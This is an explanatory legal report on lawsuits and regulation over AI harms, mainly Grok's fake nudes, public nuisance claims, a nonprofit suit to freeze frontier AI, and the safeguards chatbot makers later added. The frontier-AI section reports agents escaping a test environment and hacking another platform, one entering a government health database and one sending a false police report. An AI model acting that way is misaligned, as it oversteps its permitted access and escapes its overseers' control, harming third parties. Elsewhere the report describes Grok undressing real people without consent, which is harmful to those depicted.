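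xAI gives a more detailed defence in Britain. Jess Asato, a Labour member of Parliament who has criticised Musk, is suing in London's High Court over images that include a video of her "being chloroformed and prepared for a sexual assault". She relies on privacy and data protection law. In its written defence of 29 October, xAI says it removed the images that broke its rules, including the video. It argues that reasonable viewers would recognise the remaining images as fictitious, so they cannot breach her privacy, and that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts", according to Claims Journal's *Musk’s SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker’s Over Grok Images Suit* (2026).

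The argument about fictitious images would be a reasonable answer to a defamation claim. It is a weaker answer to a privacy claim, since a woman can be humiliated by a sexual picture that everybody knows is fake. Asato replies that xAI admits rewriting users' requests to add its own graphic details. If she is right, that admission could matter more in America than in Britain, because it would weaken any defence under Section 230.

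Asato wants an order requiring "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok from making manipulated images of her. xAI says she isn't entitled to one. She is asking for much less than the American class actions are, but if xAI had to recognise and protect her face, it would have trouble explaining why it couldn't do the same for others.

### Whether the victims must give their names

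In May, xAI asked Judge P. Casey Pitts to make the *Doe* plaintiffs use their real names, arguing that they had not shown they needed pseudonyms to protect their privacy (Law360's *DOE v. X.AI Corp. et al* (2026)). Pitts refused on 30 July, finding the plaintiffs' fears of harm and retaliation reasonable (Kim's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* (2026)).

xAI did not seem to need the names for its defence. When it tried to move the case to Texas, it told the court which notices three of the plaintiffs had clicked on and how long they had kept using their accounts, so it evidently knew who they were. Publishing the names would mainly have told everyone else, and many victims would probably give up rather than allow that.

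xAI also asked Pitts to pause the whole case during related criminal proceedings. A pause could have lasted a long time, including for plaintiffs whose pictures had nothing to do with those proceedings.

### Why xAI wants to be sued in Texas

Many companies' terms of service contain a *forum clause*, which specifies where users must bring any lawsuit. Since November 2024, X's terms have named the federal court for the Northern District of Texas and the state courts of Tarrant County, which includes Fort Worth. ABA Journal's *Your lawsuit against X is required to be filed in Texas* reports that X's headquarters are in Bastrop, which is in a different federal district.

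Fort Worth has only a few federal judges. One of them, Reed O'Connor, has presided over two Musk-related suits and disclosed in 2023 that he held Tesla stock. Eric Goldman told KQED that X was engaged in "a form of judge shopping". X did not answer questions about why it chose those courts. Transnational Litigation Blog's *X Has a New Forum Selection Clause* identified no case in which a judge had decided how to treat a clause that a company wrote to get its cases before sympathetic judges.

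Where a lawsuit is heard affects which precedents apply as well as which judge presides. A federal court in Texas follows Fifth Circuit precedent, so the Ninth Circuit's rulings on Section 230, including its refusal to let Meta appeal before trial, would not bind it.

A forum clause binds only people who agreed to it, so it doesn't bind someone who has never used X or Grok. But many victims have X accounts, which is where Grok got their photos. In their cases, courts look closely at how the company displayed its terms. A user who ticks a box accepting them is usually bound. If a website states in small print that anyone who continues agrees to the terms, the judge has to decide whether a reasonable user would have noticed that statement.

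xAI lost on this point in August, in a suit about the privacy of users' conversations with Grok. Judge Beth Labson Freeman found that the sign-up page put the notice at the very bottom, in grey and white on black, below a line meant for people who already had accounts. xAI had called this "a prominent banner". She replied that "calling something 'a prominent banner' does not make it so", according to PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint* (2026). Goldman, in *Grok’s TOS Formation Failed*, thinks the defects would be trivially easy to fix. Future victims who use Grok may therefore have to sue in Texas even though this plaintiff did not.

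Ashley St. Clair, a political influencer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York on 15 January over fake nudes, some allegedly based on pictures of her as a child. Within days the judge denied her request for an early injunction and asked why the case shouldn't go to Texas (Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (2026)). xAI updated its terms the day after she gave the company notice and argued that the new version bound her, according to Ars Technica's *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue*. She conceded that she had seen the terms, and on 23 June the judge enforced the clause sending the case to Texas. In July he refused to delay the transfer while she asked an appeals court to intervene (Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026)).

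xAI has also sued St. Clair in Texas for breaking its terms by suing in New York. The judge is O'Connor, according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026). She calls the suit "jurisdictional bullying", and in August xAI was still asking the court to keep it alive (Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*). Few victims could afford to fight the same company in two states at once.

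The clause could even disadvantage people who try to get a picture removed. According to Grok's chat page, anyone who messages Grok agrees to xAI's terms. A victim who has never used the chatbot might message it to ask it to delete a fake nude, and xAI could then argue that she had agreed to sue in Texas.

In *Doe*, xAI said that three of the plaintiffs had each clicked "Got it" on two notices about new terms and kept using X. Their lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshot of the sign-up screens, and that it had revised some of the terms during the lawsuit. One plaintiff had joined in 2009, when the terms did not bind users to later changes. Three other judges in the same federal district had enforced X's clause, but in late September Pitts refused to transfer or pause the case (Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*).

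By then the case was eight months old. More than three-quarters of the time from its filing to early December had passed before the parties knew where it would continue. St. Clair waited more than five months to learn that she had chosen the wrong court. The delay may have added to xAI's legal fees, but it also postponed discovery and any ruling on whether Grok was defective. Attorneys general have less of this difficulty because a state enforcing its own consumer law has not accepted a chatbot's terms of service.

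xAI's challenge to Minnesota's nudify ban also suffered a setback in September, when a federal judge refused to block the law (Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026)).

### The Amsterdam injunction

The closest thing to a ruling on the merits comes from the Netherlands. Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that combats online sexual abuse, applied for an emergency order against xAI and X on 19 February 2026. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) granted it on 26 March and also resolved the dispute over where to sue. Dutch law let the foundation act in the public interest without naming any victims.

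The companies said they shared Offlimits' aims and had already solved the problem. In a letter of 6 March, their lawyers "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok's current image tools let users make intimate images of real people without their consent. On 9 March, Offlimits gave Grok a photo of a real man and asked for a video of him undressing slowly. Grok generated the video without checking whether he had consented.

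The judge also noticed a conflict between the companies' claims that Grok could no longer generate CSAM and that no company could guarantee complete success. Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) reported that xAI argued at the hearing that it should not be penalised for the actions of malicious users. That argument was weaker because Offlimits had not needed an elaborate trick to get its video.

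The judge found it plausible that Grok was still breaching European data protection law, because it had processed the man's image without his consent. For CSAM, which can depict people who don't exist, Offlimits relied on Dutch tort law instead. The companies had not shown that their safeguards worked, and Offlimits had raised reasonable doubt about them. An American plaintiff would usually have to do more than raise doubt, so the Dutch ruling was fast partly because of the standard of proof, as well as the procedure. The order is provisional and gives victims no money.

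The order forbids xAI to generate images that undress people who live in the Netherlands without their explicit consent, or to produce child sexual abuse material there. It also forbids X to offer Grok while the violations continue. The penalty for disobeying is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. SpaceX could easily pay the maximum, which it would reach after 100 days, so the ban on offering Grok through X is probably the greater threat.

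Offlimits' lawyer, Karlijn Han, told Tech Policy Press (*Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content*, 2026) that the companies must stop offering the undressing function everywhere, not only in the Netherlands. The order protects only Dutch residents, but a user in Ohio can upload a photo of a woman in Utrecht, and Grok can't reliably tell from her face where she lives. Blocking the function for users in the Netherlands would therefore not satisfy the order. The simplest way to protect Dutch residents would be to stop Grok from undressing anyone who has not agreed.

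## Public nuisance and suits on behalf of the general public

Offlimits could sue over Grok without naming a victim because Dutch law lets a foundation act in the public interest. American governments can do something similar by suing over a public nuisance. They can ask a court to end the nuisance and make the defendant pay to repair the damage, without proving what each resident lost. Cities and states have used this claim against the makers of lead paint, opioids and e-cigarettes. They have won billions of dollars in settlements but have also lost badly in some courts. Plaintiffs have since made public nuisance claims against xAI and OpenAI.

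### What the plaintiff has to prove

A public nuisance must interfere with a right that the public holds in common. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* distinguishes such a right from each person's right not to be assaulted, defamed or defrauded. If a factory's waste spoils the water for a hundred farms along a stream, each farmer may have a claim, but the pollution is not a public nuisance for that reason alone. It becomes one if it closes a public beach or kills the fish in a navigable river.

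This definition is difficult for victims of fake nudes. A sexual picture of one woman violates her privacy, but even a million such pictures may only be separate private wrongs. The plaintiffs need to identify something the whole community has lost, such as the ability to use a popular website without coming across sexual images of children.

The interference must also be unreasonable. A court can find it unreasonable if the conduct significantly harms public health, safety or peace, if a statute forbids it, or if the defendant knows that it has lasting effects. Plaintiffs should find this fairly easy to prove for CSAM, which is illegal everywhere in the United States.

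States disagree about how closely the defendant must be connected to the nuisance. In some, the defendant must control the source of the harm when the harm occurs. In others, including California, it can be enough that the defendant helped create the problem.

A private plaintiff has to show a *special injury*, which is a different kind of harm from the one the general public suffers. If a fallen tree blocks a road, a driver who has to take a detour can't sue, because she has suffered the same kind of harm as the other drivers, even if her detour is longer. A cyclist who is hurt riding into the tree at night can sue, because physical injury is a different kind of harm from delay.

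### Why governments like the claim

The usual remedy is *abatement*, an order to end the nuisance and clean up its effects. If a city won a nuisance case over fake nudes, the judge might order the toolmaker to pay for a service that gets images taken down, counselling for victims and lessons in schools. The city would not have to find every student whose picture was altered, calculate damages for each student's distress, or prove which tool made each image.

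The money pays for repairs, so the victims may receive none of it. A girl who wants compensation would still have to file her own lawsuit.

Governments can also sue over older conduct. In California, no amount of time makes a public nuisance lawful, and that rule was essential in a case about paint that companies had advertised before 1951.

### Lead paint

Santa Clara County sued several paint companies in 2000, and nine other California cities and counties eventually joined the case, *People v. ConAgra*. After a trial in 2013, a judge found that ConAgra, NL Industries and Sherwin-Williams were responsible for promoting lead paint for use inside homes, even though the industry knew it poisoned children. ConAgra is a food company that had inherited the liabilities of a paint maker. The judge ordered the three companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for inspecting homes and removing lead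 hazards.

In 2017 an appeals court upheld the nuisance finding but saw no evidence that the companies had promoted lead paint for interiors after 1950, so it limited the fund to homes built before 1951. The trial judge then cut the amount to $409 million. The companies settled in 2019 for $305 million, a little over a quarter of the original sum, 19 years after the first complaint.

The companies had lost control of the paint decades before the trial. The California courts did not require control, because the companies had encouraged people to use the paint in a way they knew was dangerous, which went beyond making a dangerous product or failing to warn about it. The appeals court also readily found a public right, because it treated housing as a resource that the whole community depends on, much like the water supply.

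Rhode Island's supreme court had decided the opposite in 2008, overturning a jury verdict that could have cost three companies about $2.4 billion. The companies no longer controlled the paint when it harmed children, and in the court's view a child's right not to be poisoned at home did not become a public right just because many children had been poisoned.

### Opioids and Juul

Oklahoma sued Johnson & Johnson for misleadingly promoting opioid painkillers. In 2019 a judge ordered the company to pay $465 million, enough to fund the state's response to the epidemic for one year. Oklahoma's supreme court threw out the award in 2021 by five votes to one.

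The court's three main reasons were that selling a lawful product rarely violates a public right, that a manufacturer generally can't control what doctors and patients do with a drug after selling it, and that the state's theory could make a manufacturer liable for its products forever. The majority also thought the state was asking judges to make policy that belonged to the legislature and the governor.

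Two Ohio counties won $650 million from the pharmacy chains CVS, Walgreens and Walmart. In December 2024, the state's supreme court ruled that Ohio's product liability statute had abolished nuisance claims over the sale of products, which removed the legal basis for the award. The court rejected the counties' argument that the statute covered only claims for damages and that they could therefore still ask for abatement.

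The settlements were far larger than either of these awards. In 2021, Johnson & Johnson and the three biggest drug distributors agreed to pay up to $26 billion to states and local governments, most of which must go towards treating and preventing addiction. Johnson & Johnson also agreed to stop selling opioids, and the distributors agreed to set up a shared system for spotting suspicious orders. With later deals, the opioid settlements total more than $50 billion. The legal uncertainty probably helped the governments, because a company facing thousands of suits could win in Oklahoma and still lose enough elsewhere to go bankrupt.

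Juul also settled before an appeals court could decide whether it had created a nuisance. School districts and local governments accused it of getting a generation of teenagers addicted to flavoured e-cigarettes, and in 2020 a federal judge in California let their nuisance claims continue. Juul later agreed to pay $438.5 million to a group of more than 30 states and territories, and $462 million to six other states and the District of Columbia. It settled thousands of other suits for a reported $1.7 billion. The agreements with the states also restricted its marketing to young people. Many of the states had also sued under consumer protection law, so it is hard to say how much of the money Juul paid because of the nuisance claims.

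### Would the same reasoning apply to AI?

xAI would have more trouble with a nuisance claim than Johnson & Johnson did. A drug company can't take back a pill after a pharmacist has sold it. When Grok posted an altered picture on X, xAI's own system had just made the picture, and a company in the same corporate group published it. xAI could have turned the feature off at any time. Oklahoma's concerns about control and endless liability therefore have much less force.

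Stability AI is more like the paint companies, since it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. A California court could still hold it liable if it had promoted the model for making sexual pictures of real people. Releasing a model, even knowing that it can make such pictures, is probably not enough under the reasoning in *ConAgra*.

Plaintiffs have some evidence that xAI promoted the dangerous use. The City of Baltimore alleges that Grok made about 300,000 images in the nine days before Elon Musk posted the picture of himself in a bikini, and nearly 600,000 a day afterwards, which would be about 18 times the earlier daily rate. Musk's post may not have caused all of the increase, because xAI had recently opened image editing to every X user and the trend was already spreading. But the paint companies were liable for advertisements that encouraged people to put lead on their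 walls, and Musk's joke about using his company's image tool on real people is fairly similar.

AI companies often argue that a chatbot is a service, which helps them against product liability claims. After Ohio's ruling, the same argument could hurt them against nuisance claims in that state. The Ohio statute defines a product as tangible property, so if a chatbot is a service, the statute might not apply and the nuisance claim would survive.

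### The nuisance claims over Grok

The South Carolina woman in *Doe v. X.AI* and the teenagers suing xAI and Stability AI include public nuisance among their claims. Annika Martin, the teenagers' lawyer, told NPR that the term means "this is something that is a scourge on society". She wants safeguards that would protect a whole generation of children, as well as money for her clients.

As private plaintiffs, the teenagers have to prove a special injury, and they have a good example. Their pictures are now in a national database of child sexual abuse material, according to Law360's *Grok Makes Child Abuse Images For XAI's Profit, Victims Say* (2026). They may receive a notice whenever investigators find someone with the files, possibly for the rest of their lives. Ordinary X users who saw a disturbing picture in January have not suffered a comparable injury.

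But the more the teenagers emphasise this injury, the easier it is for xAI to argue that it violated only their individual rights. They have to show that Grok harmed the public and also harmed them in a different way. They could say that the public lost a reasonably safe place to share photos, while they lost control over images of their own bodies and faces. A judge who follows the Rhode Island court would probably still dismiss the claim.

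If that happens, it may not matter much to the victims. Their negligence and privacy claims could support both damages and an injunction, so the nuisance claim adds less for them than it would for a city.

### Baltimore's suit against xAI

The city of Baltimore is suing on behalf of its residents, but it doesn't claim that Grok is a public nuisance. Its only claim is under the city's Consumer Protection Ordinance. Still, the city makes two points that would fit naturally in a nuisance case. It says that it wants to "prevent and abate" dangers to health and safety, and it argues that fake nudes weaken social norms about consent.

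The city does not explain its choice. It may have learned from its opioid litigation, in which a jury found a public nuisance and awarded Baltimore $266 million in 2024. The judge later reduced the award to about $52 million and refused to order the much larger abatement plan the city wanted.

The ordinance avoids most of the difficult questions about nuisance. Baltimore doesn't have to prove interference with a public right, and a practice can be illegal even if it has not misled or injured anyone. The city accuses xAI and X of deceiving people about Grok's safeguards. It also says their conduct was unfair regardless of what they told anyone, because people can't avoid being depicted by a tool they don't use.

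Some of Baltimore's evidence is weaker than it looks. The city estimates that 175,000 to 180,000 residents have X accounts and were "directly exposed" to Grok's pictures or to the risk of becoming the subject of one. Its own population figures give about 173,000, and that assumes people in Baltimore use X as much as other Americans do. Residents with accounts also didn't necessarily see the pictures.

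The city also quotes a promise that Spicy Mode "does not support uploading photos of real people", citing an archived page on a different domain from the one that hosts xAI's policies. The promise would be very damaging if xAI wrote it, but if somebody else runs that site, the city will have to rely on its other quotations. Those come from X's published rules, xAI's acceptable use policy and the written testimony of X's then chief executive to the Senate.

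Baltimore is asking for the maximum penalty for every violation, the return of illegal profits, and orders restricting Grok's design and marketing. It does not ask for a fund to help victims or repair the damage, though it could have requested one in a nuisance case. Ben Yelin of the University of Maryland told Technical.ly that cities often do better with state consumer protection law than with local law alone. The difference may be small here, since Baltimore's ordinance borrows the state's definitions of unfair and deceptive practices.

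### Florida's nuisance claim over ChatGPT

Florida has brought the broadest nuisance claim over a chatbot. It sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. In the last of the complaint's ten counts, the state accuses them of creating a public nuisance by encouraging suicide, violence, eating disorders, addiction to AI and "cognitive decline". It wants money for the costs this has imposed on Florida and a court order to stop it.

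Florida defines a public nuisance as "any annoyance to the community or harm to public health". Almost any popular product could meet that definition, so a judge will probably look for a narrower one. The nuisance count also relies on the same conduct as the other nine counts, which include deceptive practices, negligence and defective design. If the state can prove those, it may need the nuisance claim only to ask for abatement, and if it can't, a judge may see little reason to call the same conduct a nuisance.

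A 2001 decision by a Florida appeals court is also an unhelpful precedent for the state. Miami-Dade County had accused gun makers of creating a nuisance and asked for an order making them redesign their guns. The court rejected the suit as an attempt to regulate guns through the judiciary. Florida can reply that a gun maker has no influence over a gun after selling it, while OpenAI runs ChatGPT and in effect takes part in every conversation.

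In September, Florida asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing AI models without safeguards from a third party and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Walker and Lotz (2026) report in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* that the attorney general considers the company incapable of properly regulating its own technology.

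The judge had not ruled by mid-November. But Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters the company had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had more safeguards in place. The timing suggests that the request may have had some effect, but it doesn't prove that Florida caused the pause, since several heads of AI companies have themselves called for slower development.

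### The lawsuit to halt frontier AI

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop the development of more powerful AI altogether. The plaintiffs are the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. They are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the California statute that San Francisco used against the nudify websites. The nonprofits say that five practices are unlawful, which Bot Mutiny lists as letting AI systems improve themselves, developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control. The nonprofits also argue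 that this conduct is a public nuisance.

Some of their evidence concerns harm that has already happened. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a test environment and hacked another company's platform, and OpenAI took days to notice. The complaint also describes an AI agent that got into an Australian government health database and another that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

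The rest of the evidence is largely the companies' own warnings. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%. Two days before the nonprofits sued, Anthropic told potential investors that an AI catastrophe might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. These statements make it hard for the companies to call the danger imaginary, but an executive's guess about the future of AI doesn't prove that a particular model is dangerous.

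#### Can the nonprofits sue?

The nonprofits may not have standing. California voters changed the unfair competition law in 2004 so that a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. Public officials don't have to show this, so a city attorney could bring the same case without this problem.

The nonprofits respond that AI has forced them to divert resources. According to Australasian Lawyer's *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (2026), they say they had to abandon planned activities to deal with threats from the defendants' systems. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) attributes this claim only to the Irreplaceable Education Fund, but one plaintiff with standing would generally be enough to keep the case going.

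California precedent supports this argument. In 2023 the state's supreme court allowed a doctors' association to sue the insurer Aetna because its staff had spent time responding to an Aetna policy that threatened the association's mission. Time spent on the lawsuit itself does not count. The Irreplaceable Education Fund will therefore need records of the resources it diverted, and will have to show that it diverted them because of these companies' conduct rather than AI in general. Federal courts are stricter, which gives the nonprofits a good reason to prefer a state court. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held that medical groups opposed to abortion could not gain standing by spending money to oppose the government's rules on an abortion drug.

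The unfair competition law may also help the nonprofits avoid the special injury requirement. As in San Francisco's case, a plaintiff can often base an "unlawful" practice claim on a law that it couldn't enforce directly. If that works for nuisance, the nonprofits would have to show only that they lost some money or property, not that their injury differed in kind from everyone else's. The companies will surely object that this would let almost any advocacy group sue over a public nuisance.

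#### The order they want

The nonprofits want the judge to bar each company from developing or deploying any AI system more capable than the best one it had on the day they sued. They also want to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable systems.

A judge would find it hard to define "more capable." A new model might write better code but do worse at biology, or have the same abilities at a tenth of the cost. It might also be more capable and much better at refusing dangerous requests, in which case the order would keep the older, less safe model in use. The second request is somewhat easier to define, because it concerns a particular way of doing research.

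The proposed freeze is also much broader than the harm the nonprofits can document. Courts can stop a nuisance before it happens, but they usually want strong evidence that it is coming. The July hack might justify an order to isolate test systems from the internet and report escapes quickly. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence of safety problems persuasive but points out that proving a serious risk does not prove that a court may suspend a whole field of technology.

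### Should a judge decide this?

Critics of governing by lawsuit have a particularly strong case here. A judge deciding whether frontier AI unreasonably interferes with public rights would have to weigh a possible catastrophe against possible medical discoveries, and consider what developers in other countries would do in the meantime. The companies' opponents also disagree about what they want. According to Bot Mutiny, another lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

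The US Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), in which several states and New York City asked a federal court to limit power companies' carbon emissions as a public nuisance. The justices unanimously refused because Congress had already given that job to the Environmental Protection Agency. They added that judges lack an agency's scientific and economic resources.

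The nonprofits can use this case in their favor. No federal agency has comparable authority over frontier AI, and Swenson (2026) notes in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that Congress has stopped short of regulating the technology. A court that refused to hear their suit would therefore leave the decision to the companies. Legislatures also made the nuisance and unfair competition statutes deliberately broad, and they can overrule a judge who goes too far, as Ohio's legislature did when it restricted nuisance claims over products.

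That reply works well for Grok. A judge who ordered xAI to stop Grok from generating images that undress real people would be enforcing a choice legislatures have already made in laws against CSAM and nonconsensual intimate images. The reply works less well for a freeze on frontier AI, because no legislature has decided how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable. A court acting on the nonprofits' evidence could more easily justify a narrow order about hacking, which is already a crime.

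## Did safeguards change, and what changed them?

The nonprofits suing over frontier AI want a judge to decide what five companies may build. Judges have so far ordered very few changes to chatbots or image tools. But Character.AI, OpenAI and xAI have all added safeguards since Megan Garcia sued in October 2024, and lawsuits may be part of the reason.

The best evidence that a lawsuit changed a product is a court order requiring the change. A published settlement term is almost as good, though a company may agree to something it already planned to do. A company's own explanation is weaker evidence, because crediting a lawsuit gives other plaintiffs something to quote. Timing is the weakest evidence, because the death that led to a lawsuit may also have led to the safeguard that followed.

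| Change | Harm and lawsuits | Regulators and new laws | Reason the company gave | Best evidence of the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022: Stability AI filters sexual images out of its training data, then loosens the filter in December | No lawsuit over sexual images | None known | Preventing CSAM; later, the filter had removed too many pictures of people | Stated reason |
| October 2024: Character.AI adds a suicide-prevention pop-up and stricter filters for minors | Sewell Setzer died in February; his mother sues the same day | None known | It takes users' safety seriously | Timing |
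| December 2024: Character.AI gives teenagers a separate model | Two Texas families sue three days earlier | Texas investigates the same month | Teenagers should have a more conservative experience | Timing |
| September 2025: OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT | Adam Raine died in April; his parents sue in August | Attorneys general write in August; a federal inquiry begins in September | Helping families guide teenagers' use | Timing |
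| November 2025: Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors | Several families have sued | Federal inquiry; California passes a chatbot law | News reports and questions from regulators | Stated reason |
| 8 January 2026: xAI limits Grok's image editing on X to paying subscribers | Users undress strangers on X; no lawsuit yet | British, European and Asian officials demand action | X later says it makes abusers easier to hold accountable | Timing |
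| 14 January 2026: X stops Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes | Still no lawsuit | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok; Britain and California investigate | Zero tolerance for nonconsensual nudity | Timing |
| 26 March 2026: Grok may not undress Dutch residents | Offlimits sues in February | European inquiries continue | xAI says it had already solved the problem | Court order |

### Character.AI

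Character.AI announced its first changes on the day Garcia sued, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. If the software detected words about suicide or self-harm, a pop-up would direct the user to a prevention line. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* (2024) adds that the app would get better at removing inappropriate content, especially for minors. Such features take more than a day to build and test, so the company must have started before it received the complaint. The lawsuit may still have determined when the company announced them.

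Two Texas families sued Character.AI on 9 December 2024. Three days later the company announced a separate language model for teenagers, a notification after an hour of use, and parental controls for early 2025, as CBS News reported in *AI company says its chatbots will change interactions with teen users*. The parents in both lawsuits said they hadn't known their children used the app, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024), so parental controls addressed one of the plaintiffs' complaints. Texas's attorney general was also investigating Character.AI and 14 other companies over children's privacy and safety.

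The third change was much bigger. On 29 October 2025 Character.AI said it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November, and would limit them to two hours of chat a day until then. About a tenth of its 20 million users were minors, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), so the company was giving up a good deal of business.

Character.AI said it had "received questions from regulators" and had also considered news reports and the views of parents and safety experts. It didn't mention the lawsuits. Regulators plausibly did influence the decision. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, was questioning Character.AI and six other companies about chatbots and children (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). California had passed a chatbot safety law earlier in October,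 and two US senators had announced a bill the day before the company's statement.

But a lawsuit prompted some of the regulators' questions. Several states began investigating Character.AI after Garcia's case, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). So her lawsuit may have influenced the company indirectly, even if its explanation is honest. This is probably the best argument that a private lawsuit led to a major safeguard, although nobody has shown that the states' questions mattered more to the company than the Federal Trade Commission's.

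#### A safeguard without a binding promise

Character.AI and Google settled with Garcia and four other families in January 2026, about six weeks after the limit on minors took effect. The terms aren't public. In a joint statement with the plaintiffs' law firm, which Duffy quotes, Character.AI said it had taken "innovative and decisive steps" over the past year and would encourage other companies to adopt similar standards. The statement didn't commit the company to keeping any particular safeguard.

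In October 2026, 40 attorneys general told a court that Character.AI's limit on minors was "voluntary and could be rolled back at any time", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). A confidential settlement term could still require the company to keep the limit, but the states evidently didn't know of one. They had negotiated with the company over their own terms without reaching an agreement.

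They were writing to a bankruptcy court because Character.AI had filed two days earlier for Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The company's filings show that the business was unsustainable even without its legal costs, as Koebler (2026) reported in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*.

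The states want any buyer of Character.ai to check ages by some means other than asking for a birthdate, to restrict minors' open-ended chats, and to remove characters that pose as doctors or therapists. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a draft sale contract left out all nine of the states' conditions. Oregon's attorney general secured a court-appointed monitor, but the monitor reviews the sale of users' data, not the chatbots' safety.

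On 2 December the company named a buyer, which had bid more than $32 million for the platform. The company says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that no accounts of users under 18 will transfer, but the accounts of minors who claimed to be adults would still do so. The judge will consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. If the judge adopts the states' conditions, a court order will finally require the limits on minors.

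### OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. The same day, the company publicly promised to do more for people in distress. By 2 September, it had said it would send sensitive conversations to a model with stricter safeguards, according to *Critics slam OpenAI's parental controls while users rage, "Treat us like adults"*. It announced parental controls on 2 September and released them on 29 September.

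A parent who links accounts with a teenager can block ChatGPT during set hours and turn off its memory, voice mode and image generation. The teenager's account also gets stricter limits on sexual, romantic and violent role-play. If OpenAI's software detects signs of self-harm, a small team reviews the case and may alert the parents.

What OpenAI's parental controls do is better evidence of the Raines' influence than when they were announced. In the same week that the Raines sued, 44 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and other AI companies, mainly about sexual conversations with children. The Raines alleged that ChatGPT had helped a suicidal teenager plan his death while his parents knew nothing about it. Alerting parents when their child is in acute distress addresses the Raines' complaint more directly than it addresses the attorneys general's letter. The Federal Trade Commission sent its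 questions on 11 September, after OpenAI had announced the controls.

In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI credits experts, the nonprofit Common Sense Media, and policymakers including the attorneys general of California and Delaware, but doesn't mention the Raines' lawsuit. The attorneys general were then reviewing OpenAI's plan to restructure its business, so the company had a strong reason to satisfy them whether or not the Raines won.

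OpenAI also said in September that it would build software to estimate users' ages. If the software is unsure, ChatGPT will treat the user as under 18 until they prove otherwise, according to *Building towards age prediction* (2025). This covers teenagers whose parents never set up parental controls. But neither measure protects adults, who were the users in most of the early ChatGPT cases.

### Grok in January 2026

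xAI's restrictions came before the lawsuits. In the first week of January, the British communications regulator Ofcom made "urgent contact" with X about sexual images of adults and children. Officials in France, India and Malaysia were also demanding action, and the European Union called the images "illegal" and "appalling".

On 8 January, xAI limited image editing on X to paying subscribers. Bernama's *Musk's Grok Curbs AI Image Editing Usage After Deepfakes Backlash* (2026) points out that subscribers' names and payment details are on file, which would make abusers easier to find. Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, said the paywall was "not a solution".

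Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's X faces bans and investigations over nonconsensual bikini images* (2026) describes the blocks and the investigation. California's attorney general announced an investigation on 14 January, and DW reported that X introduced its second restriction later that day. X said Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers.

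Ashley St. Clair sued on 15 January, a day after the second restriction. Berger Montague filed the first class action on 23 January, fifteen days after the first restriction. Neither filing can have caused the changes, but fear of lawsuits might have contributed, because Grok was posting its pictures in public, where any victim's lawyer could collect them. St. Clair had also complained to the company before she sued.

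Governments could still pose a more immediate threat than lawsuits. Indonesia blocked Grok nationwide within days, while the judge in the class action took eight months to decide where to hear the case. Musk accused the British government of wanting to "suppress free speech", but X tightened the restrictions two days after Ofcom began its investigation.

The Amsterdam court's order in March is the only one known to require a large toolmaker to change a general image tool to prevent fake nudes. San Francisco's settlement with Briver also included an injunction, but that company's websites only generated fake nudes. The Dutch order mattered even after January's restrictions because Grok could still generate them when the foundation tested it.

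### When customers preferred fewer safeguards

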